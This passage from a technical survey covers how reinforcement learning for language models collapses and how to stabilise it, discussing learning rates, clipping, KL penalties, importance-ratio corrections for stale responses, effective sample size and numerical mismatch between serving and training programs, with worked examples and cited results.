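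They argue against schedules fixed in advance by the number of passes through the data. Training on a quarter of the problems delayed the collapse slightly instead of bringing it forward, so the number of passes did not predict it. But a fixed schedule can work if the developer knows how long training should last. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters trained at a constant learning rate peaked near step 200 and fell to almost zero reward by step 280. The model avoided this collapse when the learning rate rose briefly at the start and then fell along a cosine curve to 15% of its maximum.

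### What caused the collapse

Zhang, Li and colleagues changed only the learning rate between their first two runs, so the comparison is good evidence that step size affects both the collapse and the disagreement between programs. The disagreement therefore cannot be a fixed rounding error unrelated to training. They hypothesize that large steps move the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects.

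In the zero-mismatch experiment described earlier, removing only the disagreement also prevented a collapse, so the comparison does not show that the disagreement is harmless. Both results make sense if long steps increase the disagreement, the disagreement distorts the gradient, and the distorted gradient leads to worse steps. Either shortening the steps or removing the disagreement would then help.

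Other papers emphasise different signs of instability. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that a sharp rise in entropy accompanied collapse across models and datasets, and that limiting updates by their predicted effect on entropy made training more stable. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, abnormal growth in the disagreement was correlated with credit going to the wrong tokens. The correlation doesn't show which came first, and the cause of instability may well differ between types of model.

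A lower learning rate might also only delay a collapse, and the length of the delay could help show whether steady drift or random noise is driving it. If training fails once the weights have moved a certain distance, halving η doubles the number of updates before failure under steady drift and quadruples it under random noise.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They refreshed the serving program's weights only every few updates. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate η. Some lower rates kept training stable for the whole run, and how low the rate had to be depended on how old the responses were. But a long period of improvement at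 a lower rate did not prove that training was stable.

By this rule, the collapse at step 300 with a rate of 10⁻⁶ would move to about step 3,000 with 10⁻⁷. The rule may not apply to the runs by Zhang, Li and colleagues, which used fresh responses, but a test of the lower rate should still continue well past step 3,000.

### Why clipping cannot restrain on-policy updates

Many training programs already use clipping, which is meant to prevent large policy changes. For each token, they calculate the importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. A token stops contributing to the update if its advantage is positive and the ratio has risen above a limit such as 1.2, or if its advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below a limit such as 0.8.

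Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* that clipping does nothing in fully on-policy training. If the program makes only one update per batch, the current policy and the logging policy are identical when it calculates the gradient, so every ratio is exactly 1 and no token reaches a limit. The update may then change the probabilities by any amount, but the ratios will be 1 again for the next batch because it comes from the new policy. The runs in *Beyond Precision* had clipping limits but made one update per batch, so the limits could not have prevented the collapse.

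Zhang, Kim and colleagues showed this problem with a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With one update per batch, the model improved at first, then collapsed and moved far from its starting point. With two updates per batch, clipping could act on the second update, and training remained stable. When they removed clipping from the two-update version, training became unstable within 300 steps.

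Removing clipping did no visible harm over 300 steps in a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute this to the variant's smaller updates, an explanation consistent with the other evidence on step size. A run may not need an explicit limit on how far the policy moves if its steps are small enough.

For on-policy training, their own remedy is to skip responses to which the model already assigns a very high probability, with a typical token probability above about 0.86. They show that changing the probability p of an outcome by a small amount δ requires a KL divergence of at least about δ²/(2p(1 − p)). Changing a probability by half a percentage point therefore requires about 25 times as much KL divergence at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. Plain gradient steps hardly change such extreme probabilities, but Adam can change them. Training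 was stable when they skipped these responses, but collapsed within 100 steps when they skipped the same share of responses at random.

### Early commitment and eventual convergence

The effect of step size is better understood in a simpler problem called a bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of a few options and receives a noisy reward. Each option corresponds to a complete response with its own logit. The danger is that the learner samples a mediocre option early by chance, makes it more likely, and then rarely tries anything else.

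Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, produced this failure with two options that had rewards of 1 and 0. They used the natural policy gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix so that the step accounts for its effect on the probabilities. They set the baseline to −1, so even the option with a reward of 0 appeared better than expected. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% and 22% ended on the worse option at three increasing step sizes.

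Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that the natural gradient can settle permanently on any option, including the worst, but that the plain softmax gradient converges to the best one. They also found that, without outside information, a method certain to converge to the best option cannot reduce its remaining loss faster than 1/t after t steps, and any faster method has some chance of failure.

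*Small steps no more* (2025) proved that the learner converges to the best option at any constant learning rate, provided that no two options have the same average reward. The earlier proof in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* required a small rate that depended on the problem. The newer result holds because plain gradient steps shrink as one option takes over. If the learner keeps sampling a worse option, the probability of trying another after t steps falls no faster than in proportion to 1/t. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no upper limit, so the learner is certain to try something else eventually. With the natural gradient, the probability can fall so quickly that its sum over all steps is finite, and the learner may never try anything else.

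"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose that two equally likely responses have rewards of 1 and 0.5, with no baseline. If the model samples the worse one first, the update lowers the probability of the better one from 50% to 38% with η = 1, and to about 1 in 22,000 with η = 20. Each further sample of the worse response lowers it a little more. With η = 20, the theorem still holds, but the median wait before the better response first appears is about 1.2 billion samples, which is longer than any training run.

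Simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same effect. With four options and a million steps, all ten runs converged at learning rates of 1 and 10. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best option at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The runs that converged got closer to the optimum at the higher rates, so a large step is useful once the learner has found the best option but risky before then.

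Results about the total reward lost during learning place much stricter limits on the learning rate. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) considers two good options whose rewards differ by a small gap, and several bad ones. As the learner abandons the bad options, both good ones become more likely. Unless η is at most about the square of the gap, noise can cause the worse of the two to dominate, and the learner then keeps losing reward at a constant rate for a very long time. For a gap of 0.1, η would have to be on the order of 0.01. Lattimore proved this for a continuous-time version of the algorithm. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) proves a matching guarantee for ordinary discrete steps, if the learning rate is small enough.

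Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that losses grow only logarithmically with time at learning rates proportional to the gap, rather than to its square. This seems to contradict the point above, but their bound contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of options, so it is of little use when there are many.

These results apply only loosely to language models. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* extends the eventual-convergence result to options that share features, under certain conditions, but none of the proofs covers a neural network trained with Adam. In language models too, a large early step can make a better response so rare that the model won't sample it again during the run.

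### Limiting accumulated drift

A limit on each step does not limit the total distance, since many small steps in the same direction can carry the model far from where it started. The penalty for distance from a reference model is meant to prevent this. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the resulting objective as

E[R] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this has a simple form. Define

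π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only if π = π*, so π* is the optimum. It multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(difference in reward/β).

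Suppose that the reference model gives response A, with a reward of 0, a probability of 0.9, and response B, with a reward of 1, a probability of 0.1. The optimum for different values of β is:

| β | Probability of B at the optimum | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

With β = 0.5, the best possible policy under this objective still gives the worse response more than half the time. This is the main drawback of the penalty, which discourages all movement away from the reference model, including movement that earns more reward. The penalty also takes extra computation to calculate the reference model's probabilities for every response.

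The KL penalty limits how far the model can move from the reference model before the penalty outweighs any gain in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy that scores at least as well as the reference model on the penalised objective has a KL divergence of at most 1/β from it. If two responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy also keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, although this preserves less variety than it might seem to.

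The penalty determines the policy that training moves toward, but it doesn't limit the size of any single step, so a high learning rate can still overshoot. A weak penalty barely restricts that policy either. Zhang, Kim and colleagues added a penalty to their on-policy Countdown run, trying only β = 0.001, and the reward still fell to zero around step 900. In the formula above, that value multiplies the odds of a correct response over an incorrect one by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, which is practically no restriction. In a similar experiment without importance ratios or clipping, training collapsed within 180 steps, but a sufficiently strong penalty stabilised it.

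Many developers nevertheless omit the penalty when they train models to reason, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did. They expect a model to move far from its starting point as it learns to solve hard problems, and a penalty strong enough to prevent harmful drift might also prevent that movement.

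## Reusing responses from an older version of the model

A KL penalty or a small learning rate limits how much the model changes, but any change makes the existing log out of date. Discarding the old responses would waste compute, because generating them usually takes more of it than any other part of training.

### Why logs go stale

Making several updates from each batch adds a little staleness. With four updates per batch, a common choice, the staleness ranges from 0 to 3 updates (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026, *Prosperity Before Collapse*).

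Generating responses in parallel with training can make them much more outdated. Zheng and colleagues mention a software-engineering task in which generating a single response, including tool calls and program executions, can take over 100 minutes. If the training program updates the model once a minute, it will make more than 100 updates before that response is finished.

Feedback from deployed products can be slower still. If Cursor updated Tab again without waiting for each round of user reactions, it would train on reactions to suggestions that the current model might no longer make.

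A simple safeguard is to drop responses above a certain age. But He, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* that an age limit removes more long responses than short ones, which biases training towards short answers.

Staleness is also a poor measure of how different two policies are, because the difference also depends on the learning rate. Song and colleagues refreshed the serving program's weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates while training two small Llama models. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, only the runs with an interval of 8 remained stable. At 10⁻⁷, an interval of 16 was also safe, but 32 still led to collapse. Doubling the interval roughly halved the highest safe learning rate. *Stale but Stable* (2026) similarly distinguishes the lag that engineers configure from the mismatch in probabilities that enters the update, which also includes numerical differences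 between the serving and training programs.

Zheng and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on responses that were from 0 to 256 updates old. With older responses, the model learned more slowly and was less accurate. When they removed clipping and trained on responses 256 updates old, the model at first did much better than it had with clipping, sometimes matching training on fresh responses, but it eventually collapsed. The old responses evidently still contained enough information to learn from, and the difficulty was using them without causing a collapse.

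### The exact correction

A short derivation gives the right weight for an old response. Multiplying and dividing each term of the expected-reward gradient by the logging policy's probability μ gives

Responses sampled from an older version of the model, μ, can be used to estimate the policy gradient for the current model, π, if each response y to a prompt x is weighted by w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x). With reward R, the gradient is ∇J = Σ π(y | x) R ∇log π = Σ μ(y | x) w R ∇log π = E_μ[w R ∇log π], where the sums are over responses. The last expression is an expectation over the older model's responses, so averaging w R ∇log π over logged samples estimates the current model's gradient.

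E_μ is an average over responses from the logging policy, and w is the importance ratio of the whole response. A response that the current policy would give twice as often as the logging policy counts double. The formula requires μ to be above zero wherever π is, because no weight can make up for a response that never appears in the log.

The ratio averages 1 over the logging policy's responses, because Σ μw = Σ π = 1. Subtracting a baseline still leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because E_μ[w ∇log π] equals E[∇log π] under the current policy, which is zero.

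In the earlier example, the model gave responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards were 0.5, 1 and 0. Suppose the log comes from this policy, but the current policy's probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The ratios of current to old probabilities are then 0.5, 2 and 1. The plain average of the logged rewards is 0.6. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 × 1 = 0.75, which is the expected reward for the current policy.

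If the training program leaves out the ratios and uses the logged average of 0.6 as the baseline, the average update changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.06η, +0.12η and −0.06η. This update stays the same however much the model has changed since the responses were logged, while the true gradient shrinks as B becomes more likely. When B has a probability of 98% and A and C have 1% each, the true gradient for B's logit is only about 0.015, so the uncorrected update is about eight times too large.

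The exact correction can give responses very different weights because a response's ratio is the product of its token ratios. A response of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of about 21,000 if every token's ratio is 1.01, and about 0.00004 if every token's ratio is 0.99. The first response therefore counts hundreds of millions of times as much as the second, although each token's ratio is only 1% away from 1.

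In reality, some token ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 1,000 tokens, their sum has a variance of 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5. If the sum is approximately normal and the whole-response ratio averages 1, as it must, then the average of w² is e^2.5, or about 12. The median ratio is only 0.29, so most responses count for less than a third of their nominal weight, while a few count for far more than it. The average of w² grows exponentially with response length, which researchers call the curse of the horizon.

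### Effective sample size

The usual measure of how unevenly a batch is weighted is its effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, it is 144/101.5, or about 1.4, because the first response dominates. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the weights and gradients are only weakly correlated, the variance of the weighted average gradient is roughly the variance for one response divided by the effective sample size. In on-policy training, the variance for one response is divided by the full batch size instead.

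For a large batch, the effective sample size as a share of the batch is about 1/E[w²]. With the same token-level standard deviation of 0.05, it depends heavily on length:

| Response length | Average of w² | Effective share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.3 | 78% |
| 1,000 tokens | 12 | 8% |
| 4,000 tokens | 22,000 | 0.005% |

At 1,000 tokens per response, a batch of 512 responses is about as informative as 42 fresh ones. At 4,000 tokens, the large-batch formula gives the equivalent of far less than one fresh response, so a single response would often dominate the batch. Estimates from a real batch can also be too high, because the batch may not include any of the rare responses with the largest ratios.

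### Truncating or masking large ratios

Truncation and masking are two common ways to stop a few responses from dominating. Truncation replaces any ratio above a limit c with c, so the response still counts, but less than it should. Masking gives any response above the limit a weight of zero.

Masking and truncation both make the gradient less noisy but also bias it. In the 1,000-token example with c = 8, fewer than 2% of responses exceed the limit, but they carry 30% of the total weight. Masking removes all of that weight and raises the effective sample size from 8% to 28% of the batch. Truncation removes 16% of the total weight and raises the effective sample size to 24%. Both methods understate what the model has recently learned to do, because the ratio is largest for responses that have become much more likely since they were logged.

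He et al. analyse this trade-off for a general class of methods that multiply each response's ratio by a factor between 0 and 1, keeping the average for each prompt below a cap. All such methods have the same upper limit on the average squared length of the update, whatever the delay, so they differ in how much bias they introduce. The paper's own method scales down the ratios only if their average for a prompt exceeds the cap, and it uses the same factor for every response to that prompt, which preserves their relative weights. Since the expected ratio is 1, the average over a large group rarely exceeds the cap, and the bias disappears as the group grows. Masking responses individually leaves a bias however large the group is.

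A smoother alternative is to raise every ratio to a power α between 0 and 1. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) does this, choosing the largest α for each prompt that achieves a target effective sample size. Setting α = 1 leaves the ratios unchanged, while α = 0 weights all responses equally. In the 1,000-token example, α = 0.5 would raise the effective share from 8% to 54%. The resulting weights are correct for a policy proportional to π^α μ^(1−α), which lies between the current and logging policies, so the method reduces noise but gives the gradient for a slightly older model. With responses 32 updates old, TETPO averaged 44.4% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 42.3% for the best alternative tested.

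### Scaling the learning rate to the usable data

Huang and colleagues investigated why training on old responses collapses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old, using truncation at 8 because it delayed collapse longer than the other truncation and masking rules they tried. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the logging and current policies then spiked, and both the training reward and the accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply.

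This order fits their explanation that a few responses had come to dominate the updates, but doesn't prove it, since a model that moved too fast for some other reason would also produce uneven ratios. Changing how training responds to uneven ratios provides stronger evidence. Their method, variance-controlled policy optimization (VCPO), keeps the truncation and adds two changes.

The first change adjusts the learning rate for every batch:

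η_eff = η √(s / s₀),

where s is the effective share of the batch, calculated from the ratios before truncation, and s₀ is the share measured in on-policy training. This extends a common rule of thumb for Adam, that the learning rate can grow with the square root of the batch size. If s₀ is 1 and the effective share falls to 8%, the learning rate falls to 28% of its normal value. The reference value is not always close to 1. In a task with responses of up to 12,288 tokens, it was only 0.55 even for on-policy training, where numerical differences between programs can still make the ratios uneven.

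VCPO also replaces the average reward with the baseline that makes the weighted gradient least noisy:

b = Σ w²‖U‖²R / Σ w²‖U‖².

This is the least noisy on-policy baseline from earlier with each term multiplied by w². Responses with both a large ratio and a large effect on the weights add most of the noise, so their rewards count most in the baseline. The formula requires the length of each response's gradient, which Huang and colleagues obtain without a second pass through the model, though each update takes 19% longer. The formula also assumes exact ratios. If the program truncates them, the baseline's average effect on the update is no longer exactly zero, so it can slightly change the update's direction as well as its noise.

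Each change improved stability and accuracy on its own, and the combination worked best. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ also reduced the risk of collapse, but it slowed training and lowered the final accuracy. This suggests that it is better to shorten steps only when the batch is unreliable. A very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) did not prevent collapse and lowered the best accuracy reached.

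With VCPO, Qwen2.5-7B trained stably on responses up to 128 updates old and matched the accuracy of synchronous training, in which generation and updates alternate. The 128-update run was a stress test, because the speed advantage levelled off at ten updates. At ten, the model reached 71.6% on MATH-500 in 92.8 GPU-hours, compared with 72.0% in 134.4 GPU-hours for synchronous training.

The largest time saving came on a task in which the model could call tools up to five times per problem. With responses at most two updates old, VCPO matched the best synchronous accuracy on the 2025 AIME in about 42 hours instead of 105. Training with only truncation collapsed. VCPO took 220 updates and the synchronous run took 300, which explains a factor of about 1.4 in the speedup. The remaining factor of about 1.8 came from faster updates.

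### Independent tests at longer delays

He and colleagues tested VCPO against masking and their own group scaling in a simulation where longer responses arrived later. All the models were Qwen3 base models trained for 800 updates. The table gives their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, over repeated samples:

| Model size | Average delay (updates) | Plain GRPO | VCPO | Masking | Group scaling |
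|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | about 160 | 21.6% | 38.8% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| 4 billion | about 140 | 28.0% | 33.6% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion | about 140 | 36.1% | 43.6% | 58.0% | 59.6% |

VCPO beat plain GRPO at every size, but masking did far better with the two larger models. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, by contrast, masking by whole-response ratio sometimes discarded nearly every response and stopped the model from learning.

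Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement. He and colleagues mask only ratios above 1.28, while Huang and colleagues describe masking as discarding ratios outside an interval. With long responses, most ratios are well below 1, so a lower bound could remove much of the batch. The simulation also used batches of 64 responses of up to 4,096 tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on batches of 512 with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Smaller batches of longer responses give VCPO less usable data, so it takes shorter steps. Neither paper isolates these factors, but the retest is a reason not to assume that VCPO's success at 128 updates will carry over to other settings.

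### Two ways to keep the optimum in place

All these methods start from the whole-response ratio and then limit the noise it causes. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) investigate in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* whether training on old responses can work without it. They consider every update of the form

E_μ[ω (R − b) ∇log π],

where ω is any weight that depends on the response, b is a baseline for the prompt, and the reward R may include a KL penalty.

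Cao and colleagues require only that the update be consistent, meaning that its average is zero at the optimal policy, so a model that gets there isn't pushed away on average. This is weaker than requiring the update to be unbiased, or equal to the true gradient on average. An unbiased update is always consistent because the true gradient is zero at the optimum, but a consistent update can differ from the true gradient everywhere else.

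The uncorrected update in the three-response example is not consistent. Even at the best policy, which gives B every time, it still raises B's logit by 0.12η and lowers the others. With separate logits, this only moves B's probability closer to 1. In a language model, where responses share weights, the continued updates can also change the answers to other prompts.

Cao and colleagues prove that without a KL penalty, a consistent update needs weights proportional to the whole-response ratios at the optimum, except for responses whose reward equals the baseline, because these contribute nothing. With a KL penalty, the weights can also all be 1 if the baseline at the optimum equals the optimal value of the penalised objective.

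This works because the penalty makes all responses equally good at the optimum. For the three responses above, take the logging policy as the reference model and set β = 0.5. The penalised reward is R − β log(π/μ), and the penalised optimum is as follows:

| Response | Logged probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.687 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.562 | 0.687 |
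| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.687 |

The penalty for B having become more likely exactly cancels its higher reward, and the bonus for C having become less likely exactly makes up for its lower reward. With a baseline of 0.687, every response has an advantage of zero. The average update is therefore zero no matter which policy wrote the responses, so they don't need to be reweighted by a ratio.

In practice, the baseline can be the average penalised reward of the logged responses to the same prompt, which equals 0.687 at the optimum. The update is then gradient descent on the variance of the penalised reward across those responses, so it becomes zero once they all have the same penalised reward.

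The guarantee applies only to the penalised optimum, which in this example still gives A 41% of the time. The proof also assumes that the prompt and the tokens chosen so far determine the next state. That holds for ordinary text generation, but not when a tool returns unpredictable results or a user may reply in different ways. In those cases the penalised reward is constant only on average, and the optimum need not stay in place.

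Consistency also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimum from a finite log. For that guarantee, Cao and colleagues require the log to cover the responses favoured by every policy the model might become. Otherwise a policy could look good only because the log contains few of its failures. They show that a constant shift in the baseline can relax this requirement by making the model less likely to move away from the logged responses.

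### Training without ratios in practice

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) put a similar idea into practice in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*. Their method, OAPL, generates responses with a fixed copy of the model, trains on them for many updates, then copies the new weights to the serving program and deletes the old responses. For each response it minimises

(β log(π/μ) − (R − V))², where V = β log(average of exp(R/β)).

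The average is over the logged responses to the same prompt. Differentiating this loss gives a policy-gradient update with the penalised reward R − β log(π/μ) and baseline V. For the three-response example, V is again 0.687.

The ratio still appears in the formula, but only as a logarithm, which grows in proportion to the response's length instead of exponentially. For the response whose 1,000 token ratios are all 1.01, the ratio is about 21,000 and its logarithm is about 10. The penalty measures distance from the version that generated the current log, not from the original model, so the model can keep moving further from the original each time the weights are copied.

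Ritter and colleagues depart from the theory in their experiments by using separate values of β for the penalty and for V. In the mathematics runs, they tried 0.01 and 0.001 for the penalty, but 1 and 5 for V. For a problem that the model solves half the time, V is 0.62 with β = 1, while a penalty with β = 0.01 would require a baseline of 0.99. The condition for consistency therefore does not hold exactly, and the runs test a practical variant of the method that Cao and colleagues analysed.

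Ritter and colleagues used OAPL to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, copying its weights to the serving program every 50 updates. They compared OAPL with GRPO using importance ratios and responses at most one update old. Across three runs of each method, OAPL was more accurate on three sets of competition problems, both on single attempts and when a problem counted as solved if any of five or ten attempts succeeded. Entropy collapsed with GRPO but not with OAPL. OAPL training also remained stable when the weights were copied every 100 updates. The methods differed in both loss and update schedule, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it shows that a model can learn well from responses far older than those used in the GRPO runs.

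The programming experiment used even older responses. Ritter and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to generate eight solutions to each problem, then removed the problems it never solved. They trained the model on the solutions to the remaining problems for about 400 updates without generating new ones. The resulting model then wrote solutions to 4,000 of the problems, and they trained it on those for four passes.

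On 279 problems from the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, the final model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO. The final model used about 200,000 training responses, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter early responses count as half. The accuracy comparison is less certain than the saving in data, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints on the same problems they used for the comparison, and they could not reproduce the 60.6% accuracy originally reported for DeepCoder.

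## Token-level correction and numerical mismatch

Most training systems avoid the whole-response ratio. They give each token its own ratio,

w_t = π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / μ(y_t | x, earlier tokens),

and multiply only that token's part of the gradient by it:

E_μ[Σ w_t A ∇log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens)],

where A is the advantage of the response. Using one ratio at a time instead of their product removes almost all the noise. In the earlier example, where the logarithms of the token ratios had a standard deviation of 0.05, the average squared weight was about 12 for a response of 1,000 tokens. For a single token it is 1.0025.

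Token-level correction introduces bias. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a token's ratio corrects for the probability of choosing that token given the text before it, but not for the probability of reaching that text. Suppose the first token decides between an algebraic and a geometric proof, and the model now chooses geometry 50% of the time, up from 10% when it generated the log. The first token of each geometric proof gets a ratio of 5, but the later tokens have ratios near 1. The update therefore gives those later tokens only about a fifth of the weight they should have.

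### Clipping in four cases

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues introduced the usual way of limiting token ratios as part of a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and GRPO uses it too. For each token, the training program maximises

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. The gradient of w is w∇log π, so a token contributes wA∇log π if the first term is the smaller one. If the second term is smaller, the token contributes nothing, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Inside the range, the terms are equal and the token contributes as usual. With ε = 0.2, the four cases outside the range are:

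| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the objective | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2 | None (zero gradient) |
| +1 | 0.5 | min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5 | Raises its probability, with weight 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | min(−0.5, −0.8) = −0.8 | None (zero gradient) |
| −1 | 1.5 | min(−1.5, −1.2) = −1.5 | Lowers its probability, with weight 1.5 |

A token whose probability has moved against its advantage still contributes to the gradient, so the update can reverse the change. Updates on other tokens can push a token's probability ratio further outside the clipping range, so clipping doesn't guarantee that the ratio stays within it.

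The weight in the last row has no upper limit, which makes sense if a high ratio means the model has learned to produce a bad token more often. But Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a high ratio can also be a numerical error. If the serving program gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, and a failed response pushes the token's probability down with 900 times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

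Clipping also changes the average update. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*. A token's ratio is above the upper limit and its true advantage is zero, but its estimated advantage is +σ or −σ with equal probability. Clipping sets the positive estimates to zero, so the average estimate becomes −σ/2 instead of zero, while the variance falls from σ² to σ²/4.

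### The token-level update as an approximation

If the exact correction requires a product of ratios, it is not obvious why using them separately should work. Zheng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team derive the connection in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. Write each token ratio as 1 + δ_t. The ratio of the whole response is then

Π(1 + δ_t) = 1 + Σ δ_t + Σ δ_s δ_t + …,

where the last sum shown runs over all pairs of tokens. If every δ is small, the products are much smaller still, and dropping them leaves 1 + Σ δ_t. The token-level objective is the average of R Σ w_t, or R(T + Σ δ_t) for a response of T tokens. For a logged response, T is fixed, so this has the same gradient as R(1 + Σ δ_t). The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective. Its gradient is exact when the current and logging policies are identical.

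The error grows with length because the number of omitted products grows much faster than the number of tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs. In the worst case, where all the δ's have the same sign, a value of 0.001 gives:

| Response length | Exact ratio | First-order approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.72 | 2 |
| 10,000 tokens | about 22,000 | 11 |

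So the sum of the δ's over the response must be small, not just each δ. As before, positive and negative δ's partly cancel.

Li and colleagues examine how far the actual gain in expected reward can differ from the gain the token-level objective predicts. A difference between the policies at one token changes the text that later tokens follow, so the possible error grows with each position, and its sum over all positions has a bound roughly proportional to the square of the length. For a text of T tokens, if the KL divergence at any token is at most D, the error is at most T(T − 1)D. With 4,096 tokens and D = 0.0001, this bound is 1,677, although the reward only ranges from 0 to 1. Their tighter bounds reduce it to 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the two policies, which is still too large to guarantee anything in this example. These are worst-case bounds, and the typical error may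 be far smaller.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the uniform limit on the change to each token with one that depends on position, and adds a budget for the total change so far. The paper's reasoning is that a change to an early token affects more of the remaining text than the same change near the end, so a uniform limit is too loose for long responses.

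### Separating numerical mismatch from staleness

A token ratio can differ from 1 even if nobody has updated the model. The Qwen team splits the ratio into two factors:

π_new / μ = (π_old / μ) × (π_new / π_old).

Here μ is the token's probability as logged by the serving program, π_old is the probability the training program computes with the same weights, and π_new is the probability it computes after further updates. The first factor, π_old/μ, is the numerical mismatch, and the second, π_new/π_old, is the effect of staleness. Suppose the serving program gave a token a probability of 0.52, the training program gives it 0.48 at the same weights, and later updates raise this to 0.60. The factors are then 0.92 and 1.25, and the full ratio, π_new/μ, is 1.15.

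Whether clipping removes this token depends on which ratio the program checks. Under "recomputation", the training program computes the logged text's probabilities again before updating and uses them as the denominator. This gives a ratio of 1.25, which is above the limit of 1.2, so the program clips the token. Under "bypass", it divides by the logged probabilities instead, gets 1.15, and keeps the token.

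*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* describes an experiment in which neither recomputation nor bypass prevented the reward from falling. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO kept a reward of about 0.93 when it used VeXact, a serving program that reproduces the training program's probabilities exactly. With an ordinary serving program and recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped almost to zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, it declined to about 0.4. During the first decline under recomputation, the usual estimates of KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed close to those in the VeXact run, so a developer watching only those estimates would have missed the problem.

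Recomputation doesn't account for the program that generated the responses. Bypass does, but the training program still calculates the gradient from its own slightly different version of the policy. An update can therefore improve the policy as the training program computes it without improving the responses that the serving program generates. In the first ten updates of a test on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of the changes in token log-probabilities had the opposite sign to the advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

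Two corrections used together came close to the exact-match run. One multiplies each token's contribution by the numerical factor, up to a limit, and the other discards a response if its accumulated mismatch is too large. Basing the discard decision on the numerical factor alone worked better than using the full ratio.

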